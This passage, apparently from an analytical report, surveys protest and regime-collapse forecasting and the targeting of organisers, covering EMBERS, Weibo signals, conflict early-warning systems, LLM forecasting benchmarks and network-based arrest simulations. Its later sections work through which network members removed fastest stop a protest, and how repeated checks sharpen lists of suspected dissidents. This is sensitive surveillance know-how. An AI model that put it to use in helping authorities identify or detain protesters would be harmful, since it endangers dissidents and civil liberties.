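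Some of the misses happened because EMBERS failed to read dates correctly. Mexicans used the hashtag #1Dmx to call for protests on 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration. EMBERS did not recognise the hashtag as a date. It still predicted a nationwide event for that day, but not which cities would protest or how large the wave would be. In March 2015, about a million Brazilians protested. The developers had by then switched to new date-reading software that did not cover Portuguese, so they had translated its Spanish rules. The translation worked badly, and EMBERS failed to predict the sudden rise in protests.

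Current language models would probably read a hashtag like #1Dmx correctly, so a system built today should miss fewer announcements. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, with enough training, such models could approach the level of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting competitions. That may well be right for events in general, but for protests, better reading helps most when somebody has written down a plan. Predicting a spontaneous protest also requires working out which of many possible provocations will lead people to protest, a problem Muthiah and colleagues left for future research.

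Finding news of a planned protest can also be mistaken for forecasting one. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (Shukla and Sanghvi, 2025) presents a system that finds planned protests in Indian newspapers. Using articles from early 2017, the system picked out relevant ones with 85 percent precision and 69.5 percent recall. These percentages measure how often its selections matched the judgments of people who had read the same articles. Shukla and Sanghvi did not check whether the protests took place.

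### Weibo posts and Chinese protests

Organisers in China risk much more by announcing a protest, so a forecaster there might have fewer announcements to read. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) looked for signs of protest in 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter. They compared the posts with a list of large protests, strikes and riots reported by Radio Free Asia.

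People posted more before strikes and protests. On an ordinary day, users in a given prefecture (an administrative area below the province) published an average of 2.5 posts containing words related to strikes. They published 48 on the day before a strike and 167 on the day itself. For protests, the average rose from 4.4 posts on an ordinary day to 54 on the day before. As a check, Qin and colleagues looked at coal mine accidents, which nobody can discuss in advance, and found no rise the day before. Chinese newspapers gave no useful warning of protests or strikes, whereas in Latin America the press was the best source of announcements.

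Out of 1,000 posts containing strike-related words, 312 were about strikes, and only five of those were about a future strike. Most of the others described one already under way or commented on strikes in general. The number of posts could therefore serve as a warning even when hardly anybody had published a plan.

Qin and colleagues then tested a very crude alarm that flagged a prefecture for the next day whenever anyone there used one of the relevant words. They ran it on 316 prefectures from 2010 to 2012, or 346,020 prefecture-days (one prefecture on one day).

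| | Anti-Japan demonstrations | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the list | 43 | 130 |
| Events flagged a day ahead | 42 | 115 |
| Recall | 98% | 88% |
| Prefecture-days flagged | 109,726 | 104,241 |
| Flagged prefecture-days per event caught | about 2,613 | about 906 |

The recall is high, but the precision for strikes is only about 0.1 percent. There was one listed strike for every 2,662 prefecture-days overall, and one for every 906 with an alarm. A strike was therefore about three times as likely as usual when there was an alarm, but still very unlikely. On an average day, the system would have flagged about 95 prefectures for strikes alone. Flagging the same number of prefecture-days at random would have caught about 39 of the 130 strikes.

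Much of the difference from EMBERS's precision of 0.87 arises because listed strikes were very rare and a Weibo alarm counted as correct only if it got both the prefecture and the day exactly right.

A low-precision alarm can still be useful if false alarms are quick to check. Qin and colleagues took about two hours to read the strike-related posts from the 100 prefecture-days with the most such posts. They estimated that checking all 104,000 flagged prefecture-days at that rate would take 2,080 hours, or about one year of full-time work. They also found 14 strikes that were not on their list, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct.

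However, they read the busiest prefecture-days, and a strike was probably already happening on many of them. It would be harder to recognise a coming strike from the quieter discussion the day before. They also left protests and riots out of the alarm test, because censors were more likely to have deleted posts about them. The test therefore covers strikes and nationalist demonstrations, and provides little evidence about movements that directly challenge the government, which the government would most want to foresee.

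One case suggests how officials could respond to an open call to protest. In 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a chemical plant. The city government saw the posts, turned the weekend into working days and required students to attend school. A few hundred people protested in Chengdu, while more than 10,000 joined a similar protest in Kunming on the same day. The government's measures may have reduced turnout in Chengdu, though the two cities may also have differed in other ways.

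A protest in Maoming the following year gave officials much less warning. Around midnight on 29 March, internet users noticed that an online encyclopedia had changed the hazard rating of the chemical p-xylene from "low" to "high". A proposed plant in the city would have produced it. Hundreds of people gathered the next morning, and tens of thousands joined after pictures appeared on Weibo. Officials who relied on a surge in posts would have had a few hours' notice at most.

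The posts that help officials forecast protests can also help protesters. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that Weibo had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. A government that watches these links between cities might be able to forecast where a protest will spread next, but it would still have to detect the first one.

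### Roadblocks in Bolivia

Recent forecasting systems use newer language software, but forecasts based only on past events are still hard to beat. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, built a system to predict whether protesters would block any of six major Bolivian roads on each of the next seven days. It combined weekly and yearly patterns in past roadblocks with an analysis of news headlines. They tested it on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026, using only information from before the day of each forecast.

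When predicting one day ahead, the system caught 78 percent of the days with roadblocks, and 51 percent of its warnings were correct. Protesters blocked at least one of these roads on about 40 percent of days, so someone who predicted a roadblock every day would catch all of them and be right 40 percent of the time. Over 100 days, 40 of them with roadblocks, the system would give about 61 warnings, 30 of them false, and miss nine roadblock days. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose the cut-off for a warning using the same days on which they scored the system, so the results in real use would probably be slightly worse. With a stricter cut-off, 66 percent of warnings were correct, but the system caught only a fifth of the roadblock days.

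They compared the new system with SARIMA, a standard statistical method that used only the past record of roadblocks. One test measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen day with a roadblock than to a randomly chosen day without one. Random guessing would do so half the time. For the next day, SARIMA scored 70.4 percent and the new system 67.7 percent. Seven days ahead, the figures were 60.6 and 57.8 percent. Forecasts based on the headlines alone did no better than guessing.

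However, SARIMA was often much too confident, and the new system's probabilities were closer to how often roadblocks happened, especially from three days ahead. Better probabilities help a haulage company decide whether to pay for a longer route. But more than 90 percent of the headlines did not name the road, so the system treated all six roads as one target, and a police commander could not use its warnings to decide where to send officers.

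### The uprising in Bangladesh

Unlike Bolivia's routine roadblocks, the 2024 protests in Bangladesh brought down a government. They began with students opposing a quota system for government jobs. After weeks of growing protest and hundreds of deaths, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, Siddiqui and Roy (2025) tested whether a model could have predicted each day's level of protest from what happened on the days before.

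Their best model explained 64.6 percent of the variation in the next day's number of protests, with an average error of about eight protests. They concluded that the uprising followed highly predictable patterns. The evidence for this is limited because the data cover only 66 days of a single uprising, from 1 June to 5 August. Their main statistical analysis has 488 observations, each covering one of the country's eight divisions on one day.

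Siddiqui and Roy compared their model with another machine-learning method, which explained 52 percent of the variation, but not with the simple rule that tomorrow will look like today. That rule might do quite well in a growing wave of protest, and they found that days with many protests tended to follow one another. They also tried using data from one, two and three days back, kept the version that predicted best, and then improved the score by choosing the variables by hand. When researchers make such choices using the same days on which they report the results, the results tend to look better than a real forecast would.

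One variable marked days with a "major event", such as the police killing of the student Abu Sayeed on 16 July. Siddiqui and Roy coded these days after the uprising had succeeded. An official at the time would have had to judge, within hours, which of many violent incidents would matter.

The most important predictor was recent police or other official violence against protesters, but the link between violence and later protest changed during the uprising. Siddiqui and Roy found no significant connection before 16 July between deaths in a division and the number of protests there the next day. From 16 July, when a video of Abu Sayeed's death spread online, more deaths were followed by more protests. An analyst who trained a model on data up to 15 July would have had no evidence that the killings the government was about to carry out would bring more people onto the streets.

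## Forecasting uprisings and regime collapse months ahead

A government can close a square with a few days' notice, but it needs months to raise wages, replace unreliable generals or train more riot police. Country-level early-warning systems try to give that much notice by estimating the risk of serious trouble. Their developers choose the inputs, such as infant mortality or last month's battles; the target, which is the event they want to predict; the horizon, which is how far ahead to forecast; and a rule for scoring the forecast afterwards. The target matters because most of these systems forecast armed violence, and an uprising can bring down a government with very little of it.

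### Countries at risk

In 1964 the US Army funded Project Camelot, which was supposed to produce a scientific model for predicting revolutions. The CIA created the State Failure Task Force in the early 1990s at the request of Vice President Al Gore. According to *From Iran to China*, a commentary by Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the task force's models linked collapse to a mix of democratic and authoritarian rule, high infant mortality, economic decline and divided elites.

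The group later became the Political Instability Task Force. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its best-known model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). The model had only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It predicted whether a civil war or an "adverse" change of regime, such as the collapse of a democracy, would begin within two years. An abrupt move towards democracy did not count. The model was more than 80 percent accurate in distinguishing countries that were about to become unstable from those that were not.

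A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of the countries heading for a crisis and 80 percent of the rest is less useful to a worried ruler than it sounds. If 3 of 150 countries are heading for a crisis, the model will flag two or three of them, along with about 29 of the other 147. A foreign ministry could use the list to decide which countries to study, but most governments on it would not face a crisis in the next two years.

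The model's accuracy also did not last. Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer (2020), in *The Future Is a Moving Target*, found that it peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which is a problem for any model that learns from the past.

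*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2017) compared four kinds of explanation: grievances, modernisation, resources for organising, and political opportunity. Political opportunity predicted uprisings best, but structural conditions still left much unexplained, which is roughly what Kuran's theory implies. Jensen makes a related complaint that the older models could identify periods of rising risk but predicted timing poorly.

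### What the current systems predict

Forecasting systems differ in what they try to predict, as four examples show. ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST). Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, and the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh founded ConflictForecast. Integrated Strategic Forecasting is a method from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

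| System | What it forecasts | Horizon | Protest? | Regime change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Six periods of four weeks | No | No |
| VIEWS | Deaths in armed conflict | Up to 36 months | No | No |
| ConflictForecast | A first death, or more than 50 deaths in a month | Up to 12 months | Not in its published forecasts | No |
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting | Whatever its organisers ask | Depends on the question | If they ask | If they ask |

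According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system's forecast for each province uses recent violence there and in neighbouring provinces, the activity of different armed groups, peace agreements, population, infant mortality and measures of the country's political institutions. A machine-learning model builds a series of decision trees from these inputs, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. CAST makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world. If the provincial forecasts add up to 90 events and the national forecast is 100, a further step adjusts all the forecasts as little as possible to make them agree.

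CAST also gives a range for each forecast, based on how wrong earlier ones would have been. Suppose it forecasts 12 battles in a province, and 95 percent of past forecasts there were between 6 too high and 15 too low. The range would be 6 to 27 battles. Users can then compare the forecast with the province's average over the past few months or year.

CAST forecasts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. It uses protests, riots and police violence against peaceful protesters as inputs, because they sometimes come before armed conflict, but it doesn't forecast them. The Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 would have entered its data as a protest, and a perfect forecast of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in the city that evening would have been zero for all three.

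ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025) argues that it is time "to stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". It distinguishes short-term warning, which it says researchers do well, from prediction one to thirty years ahead, which often concerns the start of new wars. It counts CAST as warning, though the methodology page calls it a prediction tool.

VIEWS forecasts further ahead. Its leader, Håvard Hegre, wrote in a 2025 note for CIDOB, a research centre in Barcelona, that forecasters lack the data to predict new armed conflicts with certainty, because they rarely have access to negotiations between political leaders and can seldom judge how others involved see the situation. They can still rank countries by underlying risk, using political systems, economic structure and poverty. Hegre gives the example of Ethiopia, which topped his group's list of countries at risk of war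 long before fighting began in Tigray in 2020.

Hegre's example comes from forecasts for 2010 to 2050. MIT Technology Review reports that what appear to be the same forecasts gave Syria less than a 0.05 percent chance of violence. Syria's civil war began in March 2011 and has displaced about 13 million people. Forecasters later began combining several models, as VIEWS also does, partly in response to failures like this.

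The Barcelona School of Economics' *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?* explains that Mueller and Rauh based ConflictForecast on articles from *The Economist*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, going back to the 1970s or 1980 depending on the paper. Software sorted the text into topics, and a model learned which changes in a country's coverage tended to come before violence. In a University of Cambridge article, Rauh describes this as a way to detect small changes in risk in countries with no recent violence.

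People can easily give such a system too much credit. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) reports that ConflictForecast detected a surge of military news in Russian media in April 2023, two months before the Wagner mercenary group mutinied. One of the researchers said the surge might have been a sign of the mutiny. DW's *Middle East* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model "anticipated" the rebellion. The researcher's claim is more believable, because Russia was at war and military news could have increased for many other reasons.

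Rauh told DW that a small change would allow the model to forecast protests, although ConflictForecast chooses not to publish such forecasts. He also said that these models work on averages and are not yet detailed enough for authoritarian states to abuse easily. But a government could try to build its own model without his help. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), a thesis, presents an open-source framework for reproducing and extending leading conflict models from public data, and tests three machine-learning methods on data from VIEWS and ConflictForecast. A model built this way would forecast deaths, and the government would still need to find out whether the same signals come before peaceful protest.

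### RAND's estimate for Iran

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes a RAND method in which people make the forecasts. It combines scenario planning, which describes possible futures without estimating how likely they are, with crowd forecasting, which produces probabilities for narrow questions. The organisers first choose the topic and the period. Experts then write scenarios and break each one down into the forces behind it and the signs that would show it was happening. The organisers turn the most informative signs into questions with clear answers. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change and the answers become known, then brief the decision-makers and start again.

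In a scenario where a regime falls, one force might be the army's loyalty, and one question might be whether a named commander will resign by June. This makes the method more flexible than CAST or VIEWS, but a good record of forecasting elections or technology doesn't show that the same people can forecast a revolution. The RAND programme that developed the method has closed. Its archive contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, and 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy.

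In an estimate published in May 2026, RAND put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year at 20 percent. The United States and Israel had attacked the country on 28 February. Their strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day, and his son now leads the country (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

The wording of the forecast therefore matters. If it had been about the removal of Iran's leader, that event would already have happened by the time RAND published. Collapse or replacement of the regime requires more than a change of leader, because the same system stays in place when a son takes over his father's office.

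On 2 December, Bremmer (2026) wrote in *How is Iran's regime still in power?* that Mojtaba Khamenei and the Revolutionary Guards remained in control, and that there was no obvious sign of anyone toppling the government from within. They remained in power despite inflation above 70 percent, regular power cuts in Tehran and a World Bank projection that the economy would shrink by nearly 8 percent. Economic decline was one of the old task force's warning signs. Bremmer attributes much of the regime's survival to hard currency from oil exports, which continue through smuggling and overland routes.

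The usual measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the regime survives to 31 December, RAND's 20 percent forecast will score 0.04. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and one of 1 percent, 0.0001. But one outcome is not enough to judge whether 20 percent was the right number, since events with a 20 percent chance fail to happen four times out of five.

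Bettors on Polymarket gave lower odds at about the same time. They put the chance that the regime would collapse by the end of 2027 at 55 percent on the day of the attack, but only 13 percent by 8 June, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). RAND's estimate was higher even though it covered a year less, perhaps because "replacement" includes outcomes that the bettors would not have called collapse. Both forecasts were for a country under foreign attack, where the regime might fall for reasons that have little to do with how many citizens are ready to march.

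### Countries with no recent conflict

Past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict. ConflictForecast's researchers told The National that about 90 percent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending. Flagging every country with a recent conflict would catch those outbreaks but miss the remaining 10 percent or so, which begin in countries that had been quiet. A warning would be most valuable there because nobody was expecting trouble. Predicting these outbreaks is the onset problem, which Mueller and Rauh (2019) set out to solve with news text in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*.

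Much of the difficulty comes from the base rate. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where nothing happens. The invented figures below show how its results would differ between two groups of countries.

| | Recent conflict | No recent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outbreaks | 300 | 10 |
| Outbreaks caught | 240 | 8 |
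| False alarms | 70 | 99 |
| Precision | 77% | 7% |

The model distinguishes the two outcomes equally well in both groups, yet 93 percent of its warnings about quiet countries are wrong. In practice it would probably also catch fewer outbreaks in those countries, because its most useful input, recent violence, would be zero in almost all of them. The Barcelona School of Economics also says that methods relying on political and social developments within a country tend to predict far too many conflicts.

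The problem is probably worse for mass protest. A lack of recent fighting usually means a country is at peace, but people who aren't protesting may be either content or afraid. A model that relied on past protests would have put East Germany's risk very low in the summer of 1989, after 36 quiet years, and raised it only after people were already on the streets.

News text can help if journalists are free to report what has changed and editors are interested. English-language coverage is very uneven. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted 63.9 articles per recorded conflict event in Israel between 2020 and early 2026, and 0.29 in Myanmar. If foreign newspapers ignore a small country, a system that depends on their articles may have little data on it until the crisis has begun.

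### Language models as forecasters

General-purpose language models have become much better at forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and software generates others from databases, including ACLED's.

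Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the Brier score of leading models, adjusted for question difficulty, improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 points, and the institute expected models to catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months earlier than the institute had expected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different sets of questions.

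A more serious criticism, for anyone hoping to forecast unrest, is that ForecastBench shows models the current market price on market questions, so a model can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough completed market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters came close but did not clearly beat it either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the argument because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the figure comes from the institute's own work.

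*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that, across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, models added almost no information to the price from an active market, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. This limitation matters less for a question like the survival of Iran's regime, because thousands of people are already betting on it and a government can read the price itself. If nobody is betting on whether protests will break out in a quiet country, a model has no price to copy and must estimate the risk from other evidence.

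Nemkova tested two older models on something closer to that task, predicting whether deaths in armed conflict in a given country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level during a 30-day period. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. Nemkova compared the models with a simple regression that used eleven facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising, but not the country's identity. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

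| Forecaster | F1 | F1 after adding recent event counts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.402 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| Always predict a rise | 0.333 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |

The language models' predictions seem to have depended on countries' reputations. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five rises that happened, including Israel's in October 2023.

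In the main test, the models received only the country's name and the dates, while the regression had data on recent violence. This contradicts Nemkova's argument that the models had all the information the regression had and failed to use it. The second test was fairer because it gave the models three months of event counts, and they did even worse. But those counts left out deaths, which the models had to predict. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make better use of a trend.

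Even the regression was not very accurate. Its published precision and recall imply that it gave about 256 warnings, 78 of them correct, and missed 54 escalations. Deaths rose in 20 percent of all cases and after 30 percent of warnings, so a rise was about one and a half times as likely after a warning as it was overall. The regression was also forecasting worsening violence, mostly in countries with continuing conflicts, which should be easier than predicting a first uprising.

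Language models have improved the sorting of event reports, which comes before forecasting, more clearly than forecasting itself. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to sort reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, including protests, riots and battles. Two models they had trained on African conflict data were right 94 to 97 percent of the time, against 62 to 79 percent for four small general-purpose models. Protests were the easiest type to recognise. A government or research group could use such tools to keep a detailed record of protests from reports in many languages at little cost.

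Researchers disagree about what now limits forecasts. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American think tank that advises on technology and national security, argues that intelligence agencies need to organise their data more than they need further AI research. Nemkova blames how models interpret the data they already have. Hegre's explanation seems the most relevant to uprisings, because some of the necessary facts are private conversations and perceptions, which even the best model could not find in a public database.

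### Reading a society's mood from outside

In *From Iran to China*, written during Israel's air campaign against Iran in June 2025, Jensen proposes that the US State Department analyse the language of ordinary people in repressive countries to detect when a regime is weakening. He thinks people reveal more than they intend to. Software would track changes in tone in online forums, new ways of describing grievances, sarcasm, and the mood of the music people play on Spotify. In Iran he saw signs that some people no longer trusted the state to protect them and had begun to blame the Supreme Leader himself instead of "the regime".

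This is a sensible place to look for the early signs that infant mortality figures miss. But Jensen does not test the method or count how often such changes in language precede an uprising and how often they occur without one. He was careful not to predict that Iran's regime would fall. It was still in power almost a year and a half later, after a second and much larger war, so the signs he described were compatible with a regime surviving that long.

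Jensen also wants to give activists the results through a secure online toolkit that would help them judge when to challenge a dictator openly. Like a published forecast, the toolkit's results could help people coordinate. Jensen recognises that the toolkit would need protection from monitoring and malware. Even if that protection worked, the regime could run similar software on the same public posts, and on private messages that foreign diplomats could not see.

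## Picking out likely organisers and dissidents

A forecast of unrest in a city or country doesn't identify individuals, so police who want to stop a protest by detaining its organisers have to work out who they are. They can look at who is connected to whom, or score people on what they write and do. Either way, arrests will stop the protest only if it depends on a fairly small number of people.

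### How network analysis ranks people

The simplest way to rank people in a network is to count their connections. A method called k-core decomposition also considers how well connected those connections are. The analyst removes everyone with only one connection. This may leave others with one or none, so the analyst repeats the step until everybody left has at least two. The people removed so far form the outermost layer. The analyst then does the same for people with two connections, then three, and so on until nobody is left, and the last layer removed is the core.

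Suppose one account has 50 followers who know nobody else, while six friends all know each other. The popular account loses all its connections in the first round and ends up in the outermost layer. The six friends have only five connections each but last until the fifth layer. The method therefore finds groups of people who are closely tied to each other, and can rank a popular account low.

### Who carries a protest

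In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) used this method to study protests in Spain, where tens of thousands of people in 59 cities marched on 15 May 2011 over the political response to the financial crisis. The data covered 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 messages about the protests, sent between 25 April and 25 May. They counted users as having joined when they sent their first protest message, and estimated each user's threshold as the share of the accounts they followed that had joined by then.

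The users who set off the longest chains of messages tended to be in the core of the network, while those who joined with few or none of their contacts already active were scattered throughout it. The police could have used a map of connections to identify who was well placed to spread a call to protest, but not who would be among the first to act on it.

The estimated thresholds were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with small peaks at 0 and 0.5. This is weaker evidence that people influenced each other than it may seem, because the estimates would also have been evenly spread if everyone had joined in random order. Someone who joined when 30 percent of the network was active, for example, would have found about 30 percent of their contacts active. The finding about position still holds, because people with low estimates mostly joined early, whatever their reasons.

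Only about 2 percent of the users never sent a protest message, so the data can't show how to tell future protesters from everybody else.

The platform that called the march, Democracia Real Ya, was about three months old. According to *Broadcasters and Hidden Influentials in Online Protest Diffusion* (2012), hundreds of groups had joined it, from small local associations to branches of ATTAC, an international anti-globalisation organisation. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues think this loose structure helped the movement by spreading early participants at random across the network. If police had detained the leaders of a few groups, hundreds of other groups would have remained in place.

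Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, studied the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, which grew from a sit-in against a development plan into huge anti-government demonstrations. They built a network of 1.9 million Twitter users linked by retweets. Users who had tweeted from around the park were most common in the network's core, and people further out passed their messages on. More than half of users were in the two outermost layers.

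When Barberá and colleagues removed the five outermost layers, the potential audience for the protest messages fell by slightly more than half. They measured the audience by adding up everyone's followers, so they counted some people several times. Removing three layers had about the same effect on the networks of the Occupy movement and the Spanish *Indignados* in May 2012.

This result is partly due to the number of users removed. Users in every layer had similar numbers of followers on average, so removing more than half of all users was bound to remove a large part of the audience. The result still matters to a government, which can't easily detain a million people for passing on a message or two. But Barberá and colleagues removed layers only from the outside inwards, so they did not test what would happen if police removed the core. In the protest networks, removing the outer layers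 reduced the audience more than the number of messages. This suggests that the core produced much of what the others passed on, and that losing it might have hurt the protest too.

Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Spontaneous Collective Action*, studied street protest during the Arab Spring by combining daily records of protest in 16 countries over 14 months with geolocated tweets. People with few connections accounted for the changes in the level of protest, while the best-connected people had no effect. Some of the evidence suggests that their efforts to mobilise others led to fewer protests. In *Organized Protest May Come From the Fervor of Crowds, Not Core Individuals*, Paul reports Steinert-Threlkeld's explanation that hearing from several people that they will protest tomorrow is much more persuasive than hearing it from one.

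However, Twitter connections are an imperfect guide to influence. An organiser who works through a mosque, a union or a football club may have few followers online and would count as peripheral. The results therefore show that prominent Twitter users did not drive the protests, but they do not rule out other organisers.

The Egyptian government seems to have made the opposite mistake. Paul writes that after the protests of 25 January 2011, it assumed that only the leaders of the Muslim Brotherhood could have brought out such a crowd and jailed many of them, though they had not sanctioned the protests. President Hosni Mubarak still lost power.

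### When removing leaders works

None of these studies could test what arrests would have done. Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?*, simulated them in populations of 1,000. Each person has an internal motivation, *b*, and an external motivation, *c*, which moves towards −1 if none of their contacts are protesting and towards 0 if all of them are. A person protests when

*b* + *c* > 0.

Once *c* has settled, this is the same as having a threshold, so someone with *b* = 0.7 joins when more than 30 percent of their contacts have joined. In each round the authorities remove some of the protesters, at random or starting with the best connected.

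Siegel gives the example of seven people, one of whom will protest whatever the others do. If all seven know each other, she may draw in two more before the police arrest her, and those two can keep each other protesting. If the other six know only her, her arrest leaves each of them with no contact who is protesting, and they all stop.

Large networks behaved similarly. Where a few people had many followers and disagreed about whether to protest, targeting the best-connected people was very effective, even when the authorities removed people slowly. In one run with 200 people, the authorities ended the protest by removing 36, and fewer than 24 percent of the population ever took part. Removing people at random was much less effective because most of those removed were followers.

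Where people had roughly equal numbers of contacts, removing targeted people worked about as well as removing people at random, so a map of the network would have helped little. Where the leaders all wanted to protest, participation stayed high even when the authorities targeted them, because enough leaders were always left. Spain's coalition of hundreds of groups looks closer to these cases, which are harder for the authorities, than to the star network with one person at its centre.

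Speed also mattered. If the authorities removed the first participants before anyone responded to them, they kept the protest from growing, whatever the shape of the network, and removed fewer people in total.

Siegel also tested what happens if people become angry when somebody they know disappears. In a network with a few leaders, a little anger raised participation about threefold when removals were slow and sixfold when they were fast. Arresting a leader angers many people at once because leaders know many people, which is also why it can stop a protest. But the size of the increase depends on how Siegel chose to represent anger. Siegel also assumed that nobody forms new connections to replace the ones lost when a person is removed, which probably makes arrests look more effective than they would be against a movement with deputies who can take over.

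### The calibration dilemma

Police who score people must also choose a cutoff, the score above which they treat someone as a suspect. Lowering it catches more organisers but also more people who are not organising a protest, and raising it does the opposite. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that better AI can't remove it, because dissidents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

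The argument from rarity can be checked with arithmetic. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent people the system flags), then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If 99 percent accurate means that the system flags 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people, it will almost certainly flag nine or ten of the threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about 0.1 percent of the people it flags will be real threats.

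The false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about 0.001 percent, for half of the flagged people to be organisers. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag one in every 100,000 innocent people.

Raising the cutoff will get the police there only if the scores separate organisers from everyone else well enough. In the table's invented example, both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. With weak evidence, the average organiser scores 2 standard deviations above the average citizen. With strong evidence, the gap is 4.65 standard deviations, which is the gap needed to flag 99 percent of organisers and only 1 percent of everyone else.

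| Innocent people flagged, of a million | Organisers found, weak evidence | Organisers found, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 of 10 | 9.4 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 of 10 | 6.5 of 10 |

In both columns, sparing more innocent people always means finding fewer organisers. But with strong evidence, the police could cut the number of innocent people on their list from 10,000 to ten and still find six or seven of the organisers, whereas with weak evidence they would probably find none.

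### Whether better AI changes the arithmetic

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. They are right about the formula, but the numbers that go into it can change. They get so many false alarms because they hold the error rate at 1 percent, and a government can lower that rate by improving its evidence or by checking people more than once.

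Suppose the police check everyone on the list a second time and then a third, with each check as accurate as the first and based on independent evidence.

| Checks passed | Organisers left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Two checks would give the police a list of about 110 people, which a small team could investigate by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human checking creates a bottleneck. At an hour per person, 25 officers could check the first 10,000 people in ten weeks. That is too slow for a protest a week away, but manageable for a security service that starts early.

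A second check helps less if it tends to flag the same innocent people as the first. A journalist who reads opposition websites and telephones activists may look like an organiser in every database. If a fifth of the innocent people flagged by the first check were also flagged by the next, about 2,000 would remain, and precision would be only 0.5 percent. Repeating a scan can make matters worse if the police act on any single alarm. A daily scan with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and errors independent from day to day, would flag 26 percent of innocent people at least once in 30 days.

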